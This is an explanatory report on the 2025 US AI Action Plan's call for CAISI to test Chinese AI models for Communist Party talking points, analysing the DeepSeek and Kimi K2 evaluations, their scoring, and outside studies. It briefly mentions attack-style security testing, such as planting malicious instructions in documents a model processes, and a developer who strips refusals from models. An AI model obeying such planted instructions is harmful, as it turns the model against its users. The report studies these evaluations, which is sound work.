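# The US AI Action Plan's directive to test Chinese AI models for Communist Party talking points

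## What the Action Plan asked CAISI to do

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July 2025, sets out the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence, from data-centre permits to workforce training. In one item, the White House recommended that the Department of Commerce study frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, by developers in the People's Republic of China (PRC). The department would look for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of the models. Talking points are positions that the Party promotes, such as the claim that Taiwan is part of China. The work would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office within the department.

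Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote the plan, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They placed this recommendation ("the directive") under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". They argue that people will learn, work and follow the news through AI systems, so developers should build those systems with free expression in mind, and the AI that the federal government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". The same heading covers two recommendations about American AI, one on a federal guidance document and one on government purchasing.

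### The testing office

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator and has no general power to license or ban products. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute studied the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them.

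Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's new name and purpose on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test for demonstrable dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. CAISI was also to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, and to assess adversaries' systems for "malign foreign influence" and for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. His list did not include Communist Party talking points, which the Action Plan added seven weeks later.

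The office still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House panel advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the plan and the first evaluation of Chinese models use the older name, CAISI. The new name matches President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", described in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office,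 according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### Open weights and service filters

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Some developers keep them private and sell access through their own servers. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. The White House praised such releases in the passage of the plan directly after the directive. It said start-ups can adapt the models without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics can run experiments that need access to the weights. It also thought open models could become global standards in some fields,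 and it wanted America to have leading ones "founded on American values".

Chinese developers also release open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. An American firm can build a product on downloaded Chinese weights without sending any questions to a server in China.

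Whether that product inherits any censorship depends on whether the censorship is in the model itself or in the software around it. When a Chinese company hosts a chatbot, its software may check a politically sensitive question before the model receives it, and may check the answer before the user sees it. Either check can block the reply or replace it with a stock phrase. Downloaded weights do not include this service filter, which runs on the company's servers, but they do include any behaviour trained into the model. If the developer chose training texts that favour the Party's account of an event, or rewarded the model for declining to discuss it, the downloaded model will tend to answer the same way wherever it runs, unless someone retrains it.

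A test of a company's app therefore measures filter and training together, while a test of downloaded weights isolates the training. The directive uses the word "censorship" for both. A government document on federal purchasing, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), distinguishes them more clearly. It lists what agencies may ask an AI vendor to disclose, with separate entries for training, system prompts (the model's standing instructions), content filters, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. The list, by White House budget director Russell Vought, would have made a good test plan for CAISI.

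### What the text commits the government to

Calling the sentence a "directive" overstates its legal force. The plan lists it as a "Recommended Policy Action", Congress did not vote on it, and it puts no duty on any company. CSET described the plan's key proposals as "just that — proposals", limited to the tools that federal agencies already have. Six months after the plan came out, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing with Kratsios, still described the plan's contents as policy recommendations that might inform future legislation. But a White House recommendation carries practical weight with a department that answers to the president, and CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models within ten weeks of the plan's release.

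The directive covers any frontier model from the PRC and singles out no company. The White House left CAISI to decide nearly all the details of the test, including which talking points to look for, who should list them, which languages to use, and whether to ask American models the same questions. The directive has no deadline or passing score, and it includes no ban, warning label or restriction on use for models that do badly.

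The words "as appropriate" also gave CAISI discretion over publication. NIST omitted them from its press release of 30 September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which states that the plan "directs CAISI to conduct research and publish evaluations of frontier models" from the PRC. Under the plan's wording, CAISI may study Chinese models and withhold the results whenever it judges publication inappropriate, whereas under NIST's wording it would be failing to do part of its job if it stopped publishing.

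The same sentence in the release also omits the talking points and the censorship, which makes a narrow request about political content read like a general mission to evaluate Chinese AI. Other summaries also changed the plan's wording. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, described the plan's recommendations as "over 100 policy directives". CSET was careful about the word "proposals" but still wrote that the plan "directs" NIST to check Chinese models against Communist Party "directives". A Party directive is an order, but people often repeat talking points without being ordered to, and a model can pick them up from ordinary Chinese news text.

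NIST's release combines the directive with a separate recommendation that appears much later in the plan, under a heading on national security risks. There the White House asked CAISI to work with national security agencies on "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It also asked for assessments of foreign systems' capabilities and adoption. Most of this repeats Lutnick's June list, in places almost word for word. The two requests call for different evidence. An evaluator looks for Party talking points by asking political questions and reading the answers, but looks for security flaws by attacking the model, for instance by planting malicious instructions in a document it has to process. "Malign foreign influence" could cover both kinds of work, since a model that repeats Party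 positions to American users might count as a channel of influence. But a model can have either problem without the other, so each has to be tested separately.

### The rules for American AI

In the first of the neighbouring recommendations, the White House wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation.

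The White House's other recommendation was that the government contract only with developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". President Trump put this into effect the same day with the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). None of the three AI orders he signed that day dealt with testing Chinese models.

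The purchasing order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order's example of the harm is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and pay the cost of removing its system.

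In December 2025, Vought issued a memo turning the order into instructions for agencies. It restates the neutrality principle without the phrase "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a technical summary of the model, and may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates the memo by describing the budget office as directing vendors to measure political bias, when the memo only allows agencies to ask for bias test results. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

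### The charge of a double standard

One objection to the directive is that the American government proposed to examine Chinese models for a ruling party's ideology on the same day that it set ideological terms for its own suppliers in the purchasing order. Those terms are not neutral on their face, since the order's account of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study and dispute both concepts, and a model that summarised the research fairly might be rejected by a purchasing officer who read the order literally. A government laboratory tests the Chinese models and announces the results in a press release, while American vendors may, as Hickok complains, test themselves.

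The administration's reply is in the order itself, where the White House accepted that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models on the private market behave, but held that it may refuse to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. Vought's memo likewise does not govern the regulation of AI outside the agencies. A customer specifying a product is different from a state deciding which products the public may use. An American developer that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and keep selling the same model to everyone else, whereas a Chinese developer must follow the official content rules to offer a chatbot to the public in China.

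This reply rebuts the claim that Washington is doing what Beijing does. It is weaker against the narrower complaint that the government has written one side of a domestic argument into its definition of neutrality. Dropping three words from a memo does not fix that, because the memo exists to carry out the order, which still stands. The purchasing terms can also affect the public, since a developer that trains one model for all its customers may find it cheapest to meet the government's terms in the public version too. The order eases this pressure somewhat, because it directs the budget office to avoid over-prescription and lets vendors be open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing their system prompt.

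The reply defends the purchasing order, but the directive only asks for information, and Americans remain free to use a Chinese model whatever CAISI reports about it. It is also fair to look at Chinese models first. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* suggests that America's partners think twice before depending on AI from companies that must follow "Xi Jinping Thought" and accept the Party's "comprehensive leadership". American developers answer to no comparable authority over the politics of their public models. The remaining double standard lies in what CAISI measures. CAISI partly addressed this in September 2025 by comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones, which, by its count, echoed a quarter as many misleading Party narratives. That comparison can show whether an American model repeats Beijing's positions but not whether it repeats Washington's,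 which the directive does not ask CAISI to test.

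## The September 2025 test of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI laboratory owned by a hedge fund. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models and reportedly cost little to train. CAISI chose DeepSeek for its first evaluation under the directive, and NIST published the results on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested R1, a May update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. For comparison, it also tested four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the American ones, cost more for similar work, and were far more vulnerable to attacks. It also reported that they "echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models.

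The government first tested R1 well before the directive. Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, wrote in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that he saw CAISI, then still the US AI Safety Institute, test the model within a week of its release. He says the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. He does not say whether that early test included political questions.

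By July 2025, State and Commerce Department staff were putting standard lists of questions to DeepSeek's R1 and to Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, which covers a memo Reuters obtained. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) carried the story on 10 July, thirteen days before the White House released the Action Plan. The plan therefore did not start this work, though it may have pushed the Commerce Department to publish some of it.

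### How the censorship test worked

CAISI asked the models 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, adds that CAISI asked them in both English and Mandarin (Remler, 2026). The subjects ranged from the Tiananmen Square massacre to less familiar events such as China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s.

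Neither NIST's release nor the press coverage identifies who wrote the questions. NIST mentions private benchmarks that CAISI built with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but does not name them. CAISI may well have reused the State and Commerce lists from July, which covered similar topics in the same two languages, though this is a guess.

The evaluators compared each answer with a list of Party talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 note on a later test, defines the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points that a model agrees with when answering a question from the set.

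An example invented for this report shows how such scoring works. Suppose the question is why China went to war with Vietnam in 1979, and the evaluators have listed four talking points: China acted in self-defence, Vietnam was serving Soviet expansion, China won, and China wanted no Vietnamese land. A model answers that Chinese troops invaded to punish Vietnam for overthrowing China's ally in Cambodia, that both armies lost heavily, and that China wanted no territory and withdrew within a month. This answer agrees with one of the four talking points, so it scores 25%. An answer that repeated all four would score 100%. A model scores zero if it declines to discuss the war or contradicts all four points.

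Deciding whether a free-response answer "agrees" with a talking point often takes judgment. NIST's summaries do not specify whether the judge was a panel of people or another language model, and refer readers to Section 7 of the full report for the method. The choice of judge matters because the American models' scores are so low. If a model is scored as agreeing with two or three talking points in a hundred, a judge who wrongly sees agreement in two answers out of a hundred could account for most of that score. Such errors would presumably affect DeepSeek's scores too, making the gap between the two countries' models look proportionally smaller than it is.

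CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights rather than the company's online service, according to both Remler and Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This kept DeepSeek's service filter out of the test. The German broadcaster DW observed that filter when it asked DeepSeek's hosted chatbot about Taiwan. In English, the chatbot wrote a 662-word answer that said Taiwan operates in practice as an independent state. Seconds later the answer disappeared, and the chatbot suggested changing the subject. In a test like CAISI's, the full answer would have remained available for the judge to score.

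CAISI's scores therefore probably understate the censorship that a user of DeepSeek's own app would encounter. The comparison with American models is also slightly uneven. OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss, but GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI presumably tested them through the companies' services, with any filters those services apply.

### The figures behind "four times"

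NIST's release gives the ratio without the rates behind it. Remler and Ticong report them:

| DeepSeek model | English | Chinese | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.9% | 9.3% | Remler |
| R1-0528 | 15.9% | 25.7% | Remler |
| V3.1 | 5% | 12% | Ticong |

For the American models, Remler gives a range of 1.4% to 3.6% and Ticong gives 2% to 3%.

NIST does not explain in the release which models and languages it used to calculate the "four times" figure. The figure is consistent with a plain average over all three DeepSeek models and both languages. The six DeepSeek rates average about 11.5%, and a quarter of that is 2.9%, which falls inside both ranges for the American models. V3.1 in Chinese alone would also give a ratio of four (12% against 3%), but NIST wrote of "DeepSeek models" in the plural, which makes the average more likely.

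The results behind that average vary widely. R1 in English scored lower than any of the American models, while R1-0528 in Chinese scored at least seven times as high as any of them. R1-0528 accounts for most of the overall gap; without it, the other four rates average 6.8%, a little over twice the American models' figure of 2.9%. An American writing in English would also see about twice the American models' rate from V3.1, but no excess from the original R1.

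A model can also repeat four times as many talking points as another and still repeat few of them. Take ten questions like the invented one about Vietnam, with four talking points each. A model that repeats one of the 40 scores 2.5%, and a model that repeats four scores 10%, although it does not repeat the other 36. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) applied the ratio to misleading "responses", but NIST had counted narratives. Ticong likewise describes V3.1's 12% as a share of its Chinese responses. Under CAISI's definition, 12% could mean that 12 answers in 100 repeated every talking point on their lists, or that 48 answers in 100 each repeated one out of four.

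A model with a low average score could still be harmful. It could repeat the official line in full on Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen while answering everything else frankly. A breakdown by subject would show whether DeepSeek's models do this, but NIST's release does not include one.

The rates also do not fit Remler's claim, made in both of his pieces, that Chinese models align more closely with the Party with every new version. In Just Security, he attributes this finding to CAISI. The jump from R1 to R1-0528 supports the claim, but the later V3.1 scored less than half as high as R1-0528 in Chinese and about a third as high in English. V3.1 still scored above the original R1 in both languages.

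### Who judges, and by what standard

The Commerce Department promotes American industry, and its testing office was evaluating a competitor of American companies. The July memo gives some reason to suspect bias, since a State Department official told Reuters the government might publish its evaluations to raise the alarm about ideologically slanted Chinese tools. Officials with that aim could choose the questions on which Chinese models do worst.

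Asking American models the same questions is a partial safeguard, since it shows that the questions do not elicit Party talking points from every model. But every question was about China, so the comparison cannot show that Chinese models are more biased in general. Testing that requires matched questions about other countries' sensitive topics. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), for example, pairs Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans.

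The phrase "inaccurate and misleading" raises a harder problem, because CAISI has to know what is accurate. Some talking points are false, such as a denial that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in 1989. Others are claims about sovereignty, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, which no test can settle. Some may even be true. In the invented Vietnam example, the statement that China wanted no Vietnamese land is close to the truth, and a model that included it in an honest answer would still lose marks. CAISI's headline covers only inaccurate and misleading narratives, but its definition of the score covers talking points without that qualification. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, is more open about this and says the study judges portrayals of the Chinese government "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". CAISI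 could have said something similar, or published its reasons for calling each narrative misleading.

Refusing to answer is also different from repeating the official line. In the July memo, officials scored the two separately, first rating whether a model engaged with the question and then how closely its answer followed Beijing's position. CAISI published a single score for agreement, yet it describes models with high scores as "more censored". A model that refused all 190 questions would be the most censored in the ordinary sense of the word, but it could score zero on this measure unless CAISI counted evasion as a talking point. NIST's summaries do not indicate that it did.

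China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), drawing on data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, reported that R1-0528 answers sensitive questions with template responses in the style of state media. It called the model the most strictly controlled that DeepSeek had released. This may help to explain R1-0528's high score, since a model that recites official language produces far more matches than one that refuses to answer. Recitation is arguably also worse for the user, who can see a refusal but may take a fluent official account for a neutral one. CAISI's measure is therefore useful, although "repetition score" would describe it better than "censorship".

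### Lutnick's "adversary AI" and the security scare

NIST placed a statement by Commerce Secretary Lutnick above the findings in its press release. He called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was much more careful in the report. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* says that CAISI called its results preliminary and acknowledged that its measurements have "methodological limitations". CAISI also wrote that including models in the evaluation did not "assert their superiority over any other model", which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's claim of dominance.

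CAISI wrote that the growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick stated the risk as fact and extended it from one Chinese company to all foreign AI, which would include models from American allies. He did not mention Party narratives. He used the word "adversary", but so did NIST when it listed CAISI's duties in the release.

Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win more support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Divyansh Kaushik, a consultant, compared Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids", referring to the Chinese telecoms company that the US government has long treated as a security threat.

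The angriest response came from Hartford, a developer who makes AI models with their refusals removed. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He wrote that it had set off a panic online, with people claiming that DeepSeek's weights were compromised or that China was spying through them, although CAISI had found no backdoors, spyware or data theft. He also accused CAISI of conflating using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, with running downloaded weights, which does not.

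Hartford is right that NIST's release reports no backdoor, and anyone who concluded from it that the weights contain spyware was mistaken. But the narrative finding does not depend on backdoors. CAISI reached it by putting questions to the weights and scoring the answers. The distinction between hosted and local use strengthens the finding, because CAISI tested the local case, which Hartford considers safe. He concedes that the models sometimes echo Chinese government perspectives, but objects that this is unsurprising in a model trained on Chinese data and is not a security vulnerability.

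He has a point about the label, because biased answers about history do not expose passwords, and the Action Plan treats the two problems separately. His explanation is less convincing. DeepSeek released R1 and R1-0528 four months apart, and the English score rose from 0.9% to 15.9% between them. The Chinese text in the models' training data can hardly account for such a large change in so short a time. DeepSeek more likely changed something in the later stages of training, whether to satisfy Chinese regulators or for some other reason.

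Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models and used benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce. On the first point, Hartford overlooks gpt-oss, an open-weight model, though adding Meta's Llama or France's Mistral would have shown whether the low American scores are typical of models from outside China. The second complaint is fair about the private benchmarks. CAISI has a reason to keep test questions private, since a developer who had them could train a model to pass. But it could release a sample of questions with their talking points and scored answers, which would let outsiders check the judging without releasing the whole test.

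## The Kimi K2 test, the 2026 reports and outside tests

CAISI's second published test for Party narratives covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. NIST published the results on 12 December. The model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the listed talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. NIST called the model "highly censored in Chinese" and "relatively uncensored" in the other three languages.

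NIST warns that these scores are "not directly comparable" with September's, when DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 12% in Chinese, because CAISI had since expanded both the questions and the list of narratives. The higher figures therefore don't establish that Chinese models became twice as loyal to the Party in three months. Each score is a percentage of the listed narratives, so it can change when the list does. In the invented example about the war with Vietnam, an answer that repeated one of four talking points scored 25%. If the evaluators added four more talking points and the answer repeated none of them, the same answer would score 12.5%.

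Comparisons within the December test are safer because CAISI also ran the new questions on some older models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and, as the US reference model, GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as R1-0528, which NIST called "the most censored PRC model that CAISI has tested". R1-0528 had scored 25.7% in Chinese in September, so the longer list seems to have made little difference to that model. It might still have changed V3.1's score, which does not appear in the December results.

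Few people outside China were likely to see the Chinese-language answers. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month.

### CAISI's reports in 2026

CAISI kept evaluating Chinese models in 2026 but published no further scores for Party narratives. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, in areas including mathematics and hacking, and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the company formerly called Zhipu, added tests of whether attackers could hijack the model and whether it refused dangerous requests, but listed no benchmarks on political content.

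*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, came out in late July. CAISI published another cyber assessment, of GLM-5.3, on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the American developer Anthropic.

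| Model | Report date | Scope | Censorship results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, Party narratives | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Capability, adoption, Party narratives | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Capability, cost | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Capability, agent security, safeguards | No |
| Kimi K3 (with UK) | 23 July 2026 | Cyber | No |
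| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | Cyber | None known |

CAISI gave no reason for the omission in its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI said that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to selected cyber tests. They also tested the model before Moonshot released the weights, so a political test might have measured a service filter along with the model. These constraints did not apply to V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which CAISI ran on servers it controlled. CAISI also already had a set of political questions from December.

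CAISI may have scores for all these models that it hasn't published. The directive lets it publish "as appropriate", and the Commerce Department had already withheld its early results on R1 for months. CAISI may instead have dropped the political test as Chinese models became better at hacking and cyber work became more urgent. Either explanation fits the public record, in which the newest model with a CCP alignment score dates from November 2025.

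### The claim that alignment keeps deepening

That record is a poor basis for Remler's claim that alignment with the Party deepens with every new Chinese model. He made the claim without a source in the executive summary of *Red Lines* in June 2026, although the next sentence, about malicious instructions, cites CAISI's September 2025 report. In Just Security that August, he credited CAISI and extended the claim to "Mandarin, English, and other languages". The second piece isn't independent confirmation of the first, since Remler wrote both.

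V3.1's scores in September counted against the claim, and the December test did not support it either. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, released more than five months after R1-0528, merely matched the earlier model's score in Chinese. As for "other languages", CAISI has published one test in Spanish and Arabic, in which Kimi K2 Thinking repeated hardly any talking points. CAISI has published no scores for the models released in 2026. Remler may know of unpublished results from his time in government, but he does not cite any.

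The evidence does support a weaker claim, that DeepSeek's models moved closer to the Party's line after the original R1. China Media Project drew a similar conclusion from R1-0528's answers in June 2025, before V3.1 reversed part of the shift. LatticeFlow AI's press release *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) reported that political bias "has intensified", but it also advertised the company's own framework for measuring such bias.

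### How far Chinese models differ

The broadest outside test suggests that Chinese models have not uniformly become more or less pro-China. In October 2026, Ozerov tested Chinese, American and other models for Vals AI with hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Some asked for facts, others for opinions or moral judgments. He counted an answer as leaning pro-China if it agreed with official positions, portrayed the Chinese government favourably, or sided with government authority. His scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and he scored mixed answers as zero.

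The Chinese models' answers varied widely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and cited the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. Ozerov's chart appears to rank the models by their lean, with Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max near the pro-China end. But another Chinese model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, is further from that end than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is closer to it than several Chinese models. A developer's nationality is therefore only a rough guide to how its model will answer.

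DeepSeek R1, the oldest Chinese model on the chart, is at the top, ahead of DeepSeek's own V4.1 Flash. This is further evidence against steady deepening, but hard to reconcile with CAISI's low scores for the original R1. Ozerov may have tested the May 2025 update, which is also called R1. His definition is also broader than CAISI's, since an answer can flatter the Chinese government without repeating any listed talking point.

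The German company Aleph Alpha reported more uniformly bad results in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article on the study, the company asked 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship. It sorted the answers by whether the model gave a balanced account, repeated the Party's position, evaded the question or refused. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases. The figure was 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral.

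Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, so it profits if customers distrust Chinese models. It also built the system that decided which answers were balanced. However, it published its method and sample answers, and it gave a very high score to Mistral, another European company selling AI. Claude's 70% suggests a strict standard, under which a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the Party, so the gap between the Chinese models and the others is more informative than the 17% to 41% alone.

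CAISI's score appears not to count refusals, so it could mislead when a model refuses often. In Aleph Alpha's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the sensitive questions. Ozerov also found a high refusal rate in DeepSeek's latest model, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. If CAISI ran its December test on V4 Pro, it might well report that DeepSeek's alignment with the Party had fallen since R1-0528, even though users were getting fewer answers. Ozerov's charts let readers choose whether to count a refusal as neutral, as fully pro-China or not at all. CAISI could solve the problem more simply by publishing refusal rates beside its alignment scores.

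### The language of the question

Kimi K2 Thinking's scores of 26% and 7% suggest that its developer censors mainly for readers in China. But part of such a gap can appear even if the developer censors nothing. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models.

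Fortune (2026) reported an experiment that helps to explain this. Researchers retrained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. The model had previously called China an autocracy, but after the retraining it described the country as democratic and invoked the Party's concept of "people's democracy". The researchers could not retrain the closed American models, so they asked those models the same political questions in both languages and compared each pair of answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A model that learns Chinese largely from texts published under state censorship will pick up some of the state's views.

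Unlike CAISI's scores, these percentages are based on which of two answers is more favorable to Beijing, so a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a recited slogan. In CAISI's September test, American models agreed with fewer than 4% of the talking points even though the questions were in both languages. Ordinary Chinese text may therefore explain a change of tone, but it is unlikely to explain all of Kimi K2 Thinking's 26%.

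*Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese from models that European companies offer. In Chinese, the French model Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang 69 times out of 70. It never did so in French or English. American models did so in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral does not need Beijing's approval to serve customers in Europe, so its training data is a likelier cause than deliberate censorship. The American models' answers show that developers can avoid the problem.

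The language of a question may also signal what sort of answer the user expects. To test this, Ozerov kept the questions the same but added a standing instruction that the model was being used by a company in a particular country. Naming the United States generally made the answers less pro-China. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents also seemed to reduce the pro-China lean. An American business would often use a model under both conditions, but CAISI's published scores cover neither.

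### Where the model runs

An American business can also use a Chinese model without using the Chinese company's servers. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service with the version hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS). They asked these two and six other models 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how much each model's answers differed from the others'.

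To do this, they converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, they calculated the average cosine distance between one model's vector and those of the other seven. Cosine distance increases with the angle between two vectors. The model's deviation score was its average distance over all the questions. As a check, they had a language model rate each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored, then subtracted the median rating of the other models' answers to the same question.

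By both methods, DeepSeek's own service stood out on questions about China and the AWS version did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about sensitive American issues. R1's writing style therefore can't explain the result on China, since it would have affected the American answers too. Unlike CAISI's test, this approach doesn't require anyone to decide which narratives are false. But it relies instead on the consensus of the comparison models, most of them Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a different set could give different results.

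Their finding agrees with CAISI's. When CAISI ran the original R1's weights itself, the model repeated fewer talking points in English than any American model. Most of the censorship that English-speaking users saw on DeepSeek's site in early 2025 could therefore have come from the service filter. DeepSeek may also have been running a later version of R1 than AWS was, in which case the weights would explain part of the difference.

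Chinese models can still repeat party talking points when they are hosted in America or Europe. CAISI itself ran the weights of R1-0528, which had the highest scores in the September test. Mendès France tested a GLM model that Mistral serves to its customers and got propaganda or a refusal in 64% of cases in Chinese and 47% in English.

### Whether the behaviour survives further training

Companies often adapt an open-weight model before using it. In their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP warned that anyone can download a Chinese model, rename it and build it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". The evidence that behavior carries over depends on how the new model is made. A company can fine-tune the Chinese model, training its existing weights further on new examples,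 or distil it, using its answers to train a different model, known as the student.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain the behaviour. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards China and endorsed fewer official positions than the originals, but that the original lean "can still creep out".

The results on distillation conflict. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) described an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models. CTGT trained a student model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused sensitive questions or whitewashed China's record. It then tested both models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. Models from four American developers judged the answers. The censorship did not carry over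 to the student. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student said the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

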